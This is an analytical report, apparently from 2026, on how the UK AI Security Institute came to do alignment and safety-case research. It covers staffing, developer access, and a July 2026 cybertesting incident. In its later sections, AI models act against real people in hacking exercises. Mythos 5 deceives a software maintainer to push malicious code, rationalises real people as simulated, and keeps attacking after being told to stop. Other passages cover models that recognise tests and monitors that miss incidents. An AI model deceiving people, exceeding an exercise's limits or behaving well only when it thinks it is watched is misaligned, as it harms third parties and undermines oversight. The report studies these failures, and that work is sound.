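One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope, and said that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment still needed attention. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treated the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. The first criticism is fair, because in 2023 the government had promised work on bias. The second goes further than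 the announcement, since the partnership's stated purpose was to assess the risks of frontier AI.

The meaning of "security" had also changed. In the 2023 policy paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attackers, such as someone trying to steal a model. An AI Security Institute in that sense would have had a fairly narrow remit. In 2025 Kyle used "security" to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI.

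### Why alignment research survived

All the risks Kyle listed in explaining the name come from people who misuse AI, not from misaligned systems. Alignment research therefore seemed vulnerable to this change. A minister looking for something to cut could have argued that theorems about debate would not help catch fraudsters.

But loss of control had been one of the original four priorities for evaluation, and the subjects ministers chose to exclude were bias and freedom of speech. A misaligned model is also easy to describe as a security threat, since one that deceives its operators and sabotages their work from inside a company's network causes much the same problem as a spy would. Alignment was probably less contentious politically than either excluded subject, because hardly anyone wants an AI system that ignores its instructions, while people argue bitterly about which opinions it should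 express.

The 2023 documents were a poor guide to the institute's later work on bias and alignment. Finding bias in training data was one of the few specific examples of research that ministers gave, and it appears in the policy paper, the press release and Donelan's letter. The institute stopped focusing on bias when it was renamed in February 2025. Three months later it published an agenda for alignment research, a subject that appears in none of the three documents.

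The institute kept some of its work on the social effects of AI. It still pays for outside projects on them, and its home page features a study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. The 2023 paper had listed persuasion both as a capability that criminals might exploit and as a possible harm to society, so the topic was easy to keep under either name.

### Reasons given afterwards

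After the alignment work became public, ministers and the institute's leaders began to describe it as part of the original plan. In February 2025 Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", DIGIT reported. In July, when the Alignment Project opened, Kyle said that alignment was "at the heart of the work the institute has been leading since day one", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project*.

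Neither description fits the record very well. The government's launch announcement listed social harms such as bias first among the risks, and Hogarth's progress report six months later left out alignment research. Kyle's remark is easier to defend if "alignment" means any attempt to make AI systems "behave as we want them to", which is roughly his definition. But that definition also covers testing a chatbot's filters, so the remark is not evidence that anyone in government had asked for work on debate.

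The official reasons also changed with the occasion. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the government said that current methods of controlling AI were likely to be insufficient for more capable systems, according to National Technology News' *DSIT launches international coalition for safe AI development*. It also linked the project to the "Strong Foundations" of its Plan for Change, a list of targets for the current parliament. By the time OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026, the research had hardly changed, but ministers were calling the fund a "flagship". In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, they valued alignment as a way to build public trust in technology that was changing public services and creating jobs.

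Of those who explained the research, Irving came closest to the terms of 2023. He was the institute's chief scientist and had been doing this work for years before those terms were set. In Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), he called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time". This roughly matches the policy paper's condition that the institute take up promising work others neglect. Transformer quotes him as adding that progress was "not happening fast enough" compared with the development of AI.

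Funding decisions are no more informative about what ministers wanted. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £165 million for defences against biological dangers, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. But the institute presumably decides how much of its own additional £120 million goes to alignment. The Alignment Project has the money most clearly set aside for alignment, and part of that came from outside the British government.

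Parliament has not pressed for alignment research either, at least in its response to the Hugging Face break-in. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister about supervising companies, including incident reporting, testing before release and talks with developers about containment. It did not ask whether anyone knew how to train a model that would not try to break out.

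### The letter and the prime minister's statement of November 2026

In a letter dated 29 November 2026, two of the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence suggests these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

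De Zoete and Burnikell's main worry was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. De Zoete and Burnikell argued that if this continues, development could speed up while people become less able to monitor it. They believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

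Faisal also reports results from the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that bear on scalable oversight. The model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. In 85% of runs, it suspected that someone was examining it. These results are discouraging for developers who hope to use one model to check another.

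An institute that studies alignment has an incentive to tell the prime minister that alignment is unsolved. But OpenAI largely agrees, so it relies on isolation and monitoring for its research models.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November and read its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported his view that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness from developers about risks, independent expert checks, and using AI for good.

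That first guardrail is close to a definition of alignment and oversight, three years after a policy paper that used neither term. But Burnham's statement is much better evidence of what the institute told him than of why it took up alignment research. He became prime minister only in July 2026, more than a year after the institute published its alignment agenda. The Prime Minister's Office also said that he had formed his view partly from conversations with the institute and that its letter had briefed him on the risks.

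The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to Kyle's remarks of July 2025, which he made to launch a fund that the institute had designed. The documents of November 2023 are better evidence, because they predate the safety-case and alignment teams. Even then ministers had some advice from the researchers. The taskforce had been recruiting for four months when ministers published the policy paper, and its staff may well have contributed to the passage about neglected research.

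## Who was hired and what they had worked on before

Ministers let the institute choose most of its own research, so its agenda depended heavily on whom it recruited. Its work on debate follows directly from Irving's career. He helped invent the method in 2018 and was still publishing on it at Google DeepMind in November 2023, a month before he agreed to join the institute. Researchers elsewhere, however, were writing about safety cases before he started, and his own work on them seems to date from his time in government.

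### Irving's career before the institute

Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and used to work on computational physics and geometry. He worked for the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital, among others, and has screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *Up*. He later moved into machine learning and co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems. He then led OpenAI's Reflection Team, which worked on the safety of very capable AI, and Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team.

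He has worked on debate, and on the same flaw in it, for three employers. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, whose experiments with human debaters exposed the flaw, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. He then co-wrote two protocols meant to get round it, the doubly-efficient protocol at Google DeepMind and the prover-estimator protocol at the institute.

He also brought a long-standing doubt about how AI companies approach alignment. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Irving recalled arguing about this with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, thought that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up and expect the good behaviour to generalise. Irving was less confident, partly because of what he had seen while training models. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that answered factual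 questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racist remarks in its answers but would readily write racist poems.

The debate safety-case sketch deals with the same worry in its claim about behaviour after training.

His background in theorem proving may also have influenced the institute's preference for mathematical guarantees. According to *Reflections on AISI*, he spent part of the gap between his last two jobs "formalising interval arithmetic", which means writing proofs that a computer can check about calculations with ranges of numbers.

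### The whiteboard meeting

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalled that while deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?" He wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard and decided there was "a ton of work to do".

Irving's account of his own hiring is the best evidence that the recruits shaped the research. The institute had a job for him before it had decided what the job would be, and it let him propose the role. He told this story in a post meant to attract other researchers, so he had some reason to make the institute sound like a place that gives researchers a lot of freedom. But the rest of the record is consistent with his account. When he arrived, most of the institute's technical work was testing models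 for dangerous capabilities and testing their safeguards, and the safety-case team started soon afterwards.

Irving's first work in government was closer to policy than to alignment theory. Within days of his arrival, colleagues asked him to help word the commitments that AI companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. The institute's *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, later presented safety cases as a way to support those commitments. In September 2024 Irving told TIME that he was leading work on what to do if the institute's tests found serious dangers. That might mean gathering evidence that a company's safety measures worked and recommending how it should release the model.

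Safety cases were therefore obviously useful to a body that tested models and advised ministers. A minister who hears that a model can help with a cyber attack will want to know what would make it safe to release, and a theorem about debate is much less relevant to the questions a minister would ask.

As Irving spent less time on safety cases and more on broad advice, he came to spend only about one day a week on alignment. He could still set the direction of that work, but other people must have done most of it.

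### What Irving expected to do

Irving joined the institute to advise on policy, not to continue his work on debate. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had thought of the move as "setting aside technical safety research". He believed then that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, which had more resources and better access to models. He now calls this "a bad take" and thinks independent researchers can do far more than he had assumed.

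Irving might be misremembering, since he wrote this two years later, but he gave much the same reasons in 2024. He told TIME that progress on alignment was too slow, so "I need to work on coordination instead", by which he meant helping governments and companies agree to avoid dangerous steps. He was also uncomfortable doing safety research at a company, because the same work could speed up AI development. He consulted many people, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

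In the 80,000 Hours interview he again named policy as his main reason for joining. He said he could do three things at the institute that he could not do at OpenAI or DeepMind: work closely with national security officials, influence policy, and be heard by other governments, which sometimes listen only to governments. These are good reasons for an adviser to join the civil service, but they would not help anyone prove theorems about debate.

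The order of the institute's publications fits his account. In its safety-case plan of August 2024, AISI mentioned debate once, alongside two other scalable oversight methods, in a list of questions researchers disagreed on. None of the partnerships it announced was about debate. The institute published its sketch of a control safety case in early 2025 and its debate sketch a few months later, thirteen months after Irving started.

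Irving probably began with safety cases because they were useful to government, then looked for arguments that would hold for more capable systems and turned to debate, the method he knew best. If he had joined the institute to continue his work on debate, he would probably have got to it sooner. Another alignment researcher could have started with safety cases too and then chosen a different method, perhaps inspecting a model's internal workings. Irving's career therefore explains why the institute chose debate better than it explains why the institute took up alignment.

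### The people who worked with him

Irving's three co-authors on the debate sketch had not come from debate research. Their earlier work compares with what they did at the institute as follows:

| Researcher | Earlier work | Work at the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate (2018) and doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate and the debate sketch (2025) |
| Marie Buhl | How developers can show that a model is safe to release; the cyber template (2024) | First author of the debate sketch (2025) |
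| Jacob Pfau | Inputs that make a model behave in a chosen way (2023); AI agents that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar settings (2022) | The debate sketch and the plan to organise alignment research around safety cases (2025) |
| Benjamin Hilton | A career guide to technical AI safety research | Sketches for control and debate, and the alignment research agenda (2025) |

**Marie Buhl** worked on safety cases before she joined the institute, and continued to do so there. She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then worked at Rethink Priorities on how entrepreneurs could reduce global risks. As a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), she explored how developers could provide assurance that their systems were safe before releasing them, according to IAPS's profile *Marie Buhl*. She later returned to GovAI as a research scholar to study how safety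 cases could be used in governing AI. GovAI's profile *Marie Buhl* lists the cyber template among her publications.

**Jacob Pfau** had researched alignment but apparently not debate. He was a doctoral student in the NYU Alignment Research Group, where he tried to show that language models could fail to "generalize honestly", in the words of NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*. His CV from about 2024 listed nine publications, several about AI in dermatology and none about debate. His closest work to debate was a master's dissertation in philosophy about AI systems that bluff in games.

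Some of his earlier research resembles other parts of the institute's agenda. In 2023 he and his colleagues used language models that work backwards, from an output to the text that might have produced it, to find inputs that produce particular behaviour. The alignment team's problem of "eliciting bad contexts" is very similar. His 2022 work on agents that learn the wrong goal addresses the same danger as the sketch's claim about behaviour after training. At the institute he moved into scalable oversight and alignment safety cases, which MATS's profile *Jacob Pfau* describes as his recent work.

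**Benjamin Hilton**, who led the alignment team, had more experience of government than of alignment research. He had been a policy adviser in the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for International Trade, and has master's degrees in economics and theoretical physics. He was a research analyst at 80,000 Hours, whose *Author archive* includes his review of technical AI safety research as a career. This was useful preparation for a job that required him to divide the field into problems and persuade outsiders to work on them. His forum profile, *Benjamin Hilton*, also lists *Automation collapse*, a late-2024 post that predates the control and debate sketches.

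In early 2026 Hilton, who had built an alignment programme with Irving, was also recruiting for a new team that would model how AI agents could cause harm and look for practical ways to prevent it. Irving was to advise the team. Its work was closely tied to the AI Security Institute's position within the state. In the job advertisement, the institute stressed measures that the British government was "well-placed to implement" and expertise available only in government, especially in national security.

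Other recruits came from the same few places. Asa Cooper Stickland, who works on AI control at the institute, had, like Pfau, been a researcher under Sam Bowman at NYU, according to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*. Alex Holness-Tofts, who ran strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, had built a headhunting service at 80,000 Hours that placed more than fifty people in AI safety and governance jobs, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

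Pfau, Stickland and Holness-Tofts therefore already belonged to a small community that took the risk of misaligned AI seriously. They probably needed little persuading that the institute should work on it. But the interest in debate seems to have come from Irving, since Buhl, Pfau and Hilton started working on it only after they began working with him.

### Safety cases before Irving arrived

The main academic proposal for AI safety cases appeared in March 2024, a month before Irving started. In it, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

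- The system is incapable of causing a catastrophe.
- It could cause one, but control measures would prevent it.
- It could get past those measures, but it can be trusted not to cause harm.
- Credible AI advisers have judged it to be safe.

The institute's later work closely follows the first three kinds of argument. Its cyber template is an inability argument, an idea the institute credited to Clymer and colleagues when it announced the template. Its control sketch is an argument of the second kind, and its debate sketch is an argument of the third.

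Four people wrote the March paper, and none of them worked at the institute when they published it. One of them, David Krueger of Cambridge, had recently spent six months helping to set up the institute. He could have discussed safety cases with the staff there, but nothing in the published record shows that he did.

The taskforce also had a link to the engineering tradition that safety cases come from. In its first progress report in September 2023, it announced a collaboration with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in checking software for safety-critical systems, led the firm's side of the work (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). She had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, at OpenAI. The collaboration was about cybersecurity risks, though, not how to write safety cases.

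By the end of 2024, other researchers treated the institute as one of several sources on safety cases. Apollo Research cited Clymer and colleagues, Irving's plan and a paper by Buhl and colleagues together when it introduced its own work on AI systems that might scheme against their developers. GovAI was already studying safety cases and two AI companies had included them in their plans, so the institute would probably have taken an interest even if Irving had stayed at DeepMind. It is much less clear who else would have started a government programme on debate.

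### The other research directors

By February 2024 the institute had appointed three research directors: Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. If Summerfield and Gal also built teams around their earlier research, Irving's influence would reflect how the institute normally treats its senior scientists.

Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. He came to lead the institute's research on how AI affects society, some of which suits a scientist who studies how people think. In 2025 the institute published experiments showing that chatbots could change people's political opinions. In 2026 it tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, using questions based on what real users say.

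The institute had wanted research on society before it hired Summerfield. In September 2023 the taskforce took on two researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations". The following month, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI. By February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to collaborate differently, partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the progress report that described this change, also announced Summerfield's appointment and the subject he would work on. The institute already had that area of work and found a suitable person to run it, whereas Irving received an offer first and then suggested the work himself.

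Gal joined the taskforce in September 2023 and kept his post at Oxford, where he runs a machine-learning group. He became known for research on how neural networks can estimate their own uncertainty. That research is not closely related to most of the institute's best-known work, so his case gives even less support to the idea that directors simply continued their own research.

Xander Davies, one of Gal's students, founded the institute's safeguards team, which tries to trick models into giving dangerous answers. Davies was on the institute's founding team and began his doctorate only in 2024, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*. He had earlier studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded the Harvard AI Safety Team. So the institute seems to have influenced the research in Gal's Oxford group at least as much as the group influenced the institute. Testing safeguards was also one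 of the tasks ministers listed in 2023, so the institute would have needed such a team whoever its directors were.

The comparison suggests that research directors could not automatically build programmes around their past papers. Irving had unusual freedom, perhaps because ministers had been vague about "foundational" research and much more specific about testing and social harms.

### The alignment researchers of 2023

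Alignment researchers were involved well before Irving arrived. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first advisory board, announced in September 2023, included Paul Christiano, whom the taskforce described as one of the leading researchers in alignment. He had co-written the original debate paper and the later one on obfuscated arguments, run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, and co-founded the Alignment Research Center. He later took a post in the US government.

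Krueger, who led a university research group on deep learning and alignment, worked with the taskforce as it decided what research to do. Its staff included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which work on risks from advanced AI. The taskforce also hired ARC Evals, the testing arm of Christiano's organisation, as a partner. Barnes, who had run the debate experiments at OpenAI, led ARC Evals.

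By September 2023 the taskforce was in contact with both researchers whose paper had exposed debate's main flaw, but it asked Barnes's organisation for help with testing, not debate. The taskforce was busy preparing for the Bletchley Park summit that November. When Irving arrived seven months later, evaluations still made up most of the technical work.

This counts against the idea that any group with enough alignment researchers will end up doing alignment research. Christiano was only an adviser and Krueger returned to academia after about six months, whereas Irving was a full-time director who could recruit a team. He also arrived at a better time, after the summit, when the institute had a permanent role and 23 technical researchers had joined. It is hard to separate his influence from the effect of the organisation having time to plan. Christiano or Krueger might have built something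 similar in the same position.

### Why the institute wanted Irving

Irving's appointment may partly show what the institute already wanted, since hiring someone is also a way of choosing an agenda. When Hogarth and Nitarshan Rajkumar began recruiting for the taskforce in July 2023, a potential recruit told them, "I don't know if you'll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth repeated the remark with satisfaction when he announced the appointment. He did not say who had approached whom, but hiring Irving had evidently been a measure of success from the start.

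In the announcement, Hogarth described Irving as "best known for debate", which he explained as an approach to aligning superhuman AI. He wrote in the same report that the institute now wanted to "look beyond evaluations" and would soon say more about its foundational safety research. Irving may have been hired to carry out this plan, but he had accepted the job two months earlier, so the plan could have come from him. Hogarth also described the purpose of the research as developing further tools for measuring AI systems and their risks, which is different from alignment.

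Hogarth was interested in alignment before the institute existed. In April 2023, two months before he became chair of the taskforce, he published an essay in the Financial Times, reposted by Today in the Markets as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. In it, he called alignment "essentially an unsolved research problem" and the number of people working on it "vanishingly small". His research for a 2021 report had found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the leading AI companies. They made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's. He had also found it hard to persuade other investors to put money into alignment.

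The government chose a chair, Hogarth, who had publicly complained that too few people worked on alignment and too little money went into it. Within about two years, the institute had an alignment team and a fund to pay outside researchers. The essay doesn't prove that Hogarth planned this. Most of his recommendations were about slowing and regulating AI companies, and he left alignment research out of his May 2024 progress report. But the essay suggests that he cared about alignment before Irving arrived, so Irving probably didn't push an indifferent organisation in a new direction by accident.

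Pay may have affected who was willing to join. The institute pays staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic, whose value has since risen enormously. People who give up that much money are likely to think that advanced AI is dangerous and that the companies will not deal with the danger on their own. Recruiting experts on these terms will produce a staff inclined towards alignment research, even if nobody plans it.

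The shortage of senior researchers would have given Irving's preferences more influence. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than experienced ones. Junior researchers keen to work on alignment still need someone to tell them which problems are worth a year of effort, and few people at the institute besides Irving could do that.

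## What access to AI companies made possible

Some of the institute's alignment research depends on models and records that only AI companies can supply, and the companies can change the terms on which they supply them. Irving and his colleagues didn't need that access for their theorems about debate, which they could have proved at a university.

### What the developers provide

Before the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the institute test their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). No law requires this, so a company can release a model without submitting it for testing.

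Companies that take part can give the institute more access than paying customers get. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. For some models, its researchers can also read the whole chain of thought instead of a summary. Both are useful for alignment research, because a filter that stops a harmful action hides what the model would have done next, and a summary may leave out the model's justification for the action.

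In December 2025, Google DeepMind extended its arrangement with the institute from testing to joint research. It agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two planned to publish together on subjects such as monitoring a model's chain of thought.

Even so, the institute's researchers usually do not see the details of how a developer trained a model. This became a problem in 2026, when they tried to explain why a model had misbehaved.

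### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI and data affect society, thought in May 2024 that voluntary access was failing. Three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had asked for. Those that cooperated usually let it send prompts to a model and read the replies, but not examine the training data. AISI might also test one version of a model while the public used another. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the arrangement to testing medicines by the manufacturer's standards, with no power to refuse approval.

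It wanted Parliament to give AISI and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block unsafe releases. Britain could make cooperation a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people. This would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, well above AISI's present budget.

The complaints about the quality of access are now partly out of date, because the institute has agreements with the major developers and can sometimes examine a model's full reasoning with the filters off. But companies still decide whether to take part, and the institute still has little access to training data. The worry about versions also remains, because a developer can change a model between a snapshot and the final release. The institute ran some of its early alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot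 of Claude Opus 4.5.

### Research sorted by the access it needs

The institute's alignment and safety-case research ranges from work that needs nothing from a developer to work that is barely possible outside one:

| Research | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|
| Theorems about debate | Nothing |
| Safety-case sketches and templates | Nothing essential, though talking to developers makes the details more realistic |
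| Experiments on debate | Models that anyone can download or pay to use |
| Studies of how unreleased models behave | The models themselves, preferably with filters off and the full chain of thought |
| Research into which part of training caused a behaviour | Training records, and often the means to repeat the training |

The institute consulted two developers about safety cases in 2024, but a safety-case sketch describes a hypothetical system, so writing one doesn't require access to a real system. Arcadia Alignment's experiment on debate used models that outsiders can also use, so the main obstacle to repeating it would be cost.

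The institute could study an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 only because Anthropic supplied it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models, including the snapshot, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, a danger close to the one in the debate safety-case sketch. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to engage with the research. A company that planned to automate its safety research would want to know this before relying on either model.

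Irving would leave the work in the last row of the table mostly to the companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that some research runs most smoothly inside them, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or full internal access to the strongest models. Internal access means inspecting and altering the network itself, as well as reading its output.

But he thought people at AI companies could easily come to see this as the only research that mattered. He blamed that habit, along with shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink", for the narrow range of safety strategies the companies pursue. He himself underrated independent research when he left DeepMind. He now thinks some of the institute's work is good because the institute is part of the government, and some because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. The work on debate seems to belong to the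 second group.

### Why Mythos 5 acted against real people

One revealing study of this kind began with an accident during the institute's own testing. In July 2026, it was testing the hacking ability of seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, a model acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and deceived its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

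The institute was partly responsible. It had switched off the developers' filters and left the internet connection open, and it had no monitoring designed for watching the runs live. Its mistakes in some of the instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules. Those mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because models also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

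Better containment could have prevented the incident, whatever the model tried to do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that the institute also investigated the model's behaviour because people increasingly leave AI systems to work unsupervised on long tasks.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, wanted to know whether this was a reasonable mistake, whether it explained the attack, and whether other models would do the same. They reconstructed the situation as follows:

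1. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code.
2. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached a real person.
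4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules of the exercise.

They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 for each model.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it was working on the task, it continued attacking in all 25 trials, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25 trials.

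The model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when asked, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Irving had seen something similar at DeepMind, where Sparrow behaved well when answering questions but not when writing poems.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

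### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file written for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the surroundings were artificial, even though the year was 2026.

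The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task instead of the one the evidence supports. One of their reasons is that all the invalid arguments they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real. Most of the good evidence supported that conclusion, so mistakes were likely to favour the opposite one. A second experiment with a simulated maintainer would help show whether the model was biased or just careless.

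Two other results support their explanation better. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support that claim.

If the explanation is right, it is a problem for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic had investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

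### How common the behaviour was

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
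| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently on a real network, although the attacks broke its instructions either way. Opus 4.8 ran out of context before the end in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% figure may be too low.

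The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 may overstate the progress, because the newer Anthropic models were also much better at recognising an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well once deployed.

### Anthropic's parallel analysis

Anthropic published its own investigation on 23 October 2026, the same day as the institute. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. It called the deception of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It also considered the case about as serious as another Mythos 5 incident it had disclosed in September.

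XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they compared, and that newer models behaved far better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training might have helped, but the institute could not rule out that the newer models behaved better because they had recognised the test.

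The investigations were not fully independent. The two groups discussed their findings as they worked, and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. The institute is giving transcripts and access to METR, which evaluates AI systems, for a separate review. Still, the institute reached a less favourable conclusion about the newer models than their developer, Anthropic, did. That is mildly reassuring, because the institute depends on Anthropic for access and Anthropic helps fund the Alignment Project.

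Neither side can easily settle the disagreement. The institute's researchers wrote that they lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic has that information but has a commercial interest in the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended further work by people with detailed knowledge of the training, which in practice means the companies or somebody they trust with their records.

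Researchers without special access could not have done this study, because they could not have run Mythos 5 with its filters off or read its full reasoning. They might have learned of the incident from the maintainer, but the institute's researchers described the chain of thought as crucial to understanding it.

### The interruption of September and October 2026

The US government had begun to influence who could use new American models before it intervened over the institute. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 9 September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without submitting it to the institute.

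The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

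On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. Developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic's interruption had begun before Politico's report, since the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

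The institute's clearest loss was the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to the model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld anything.

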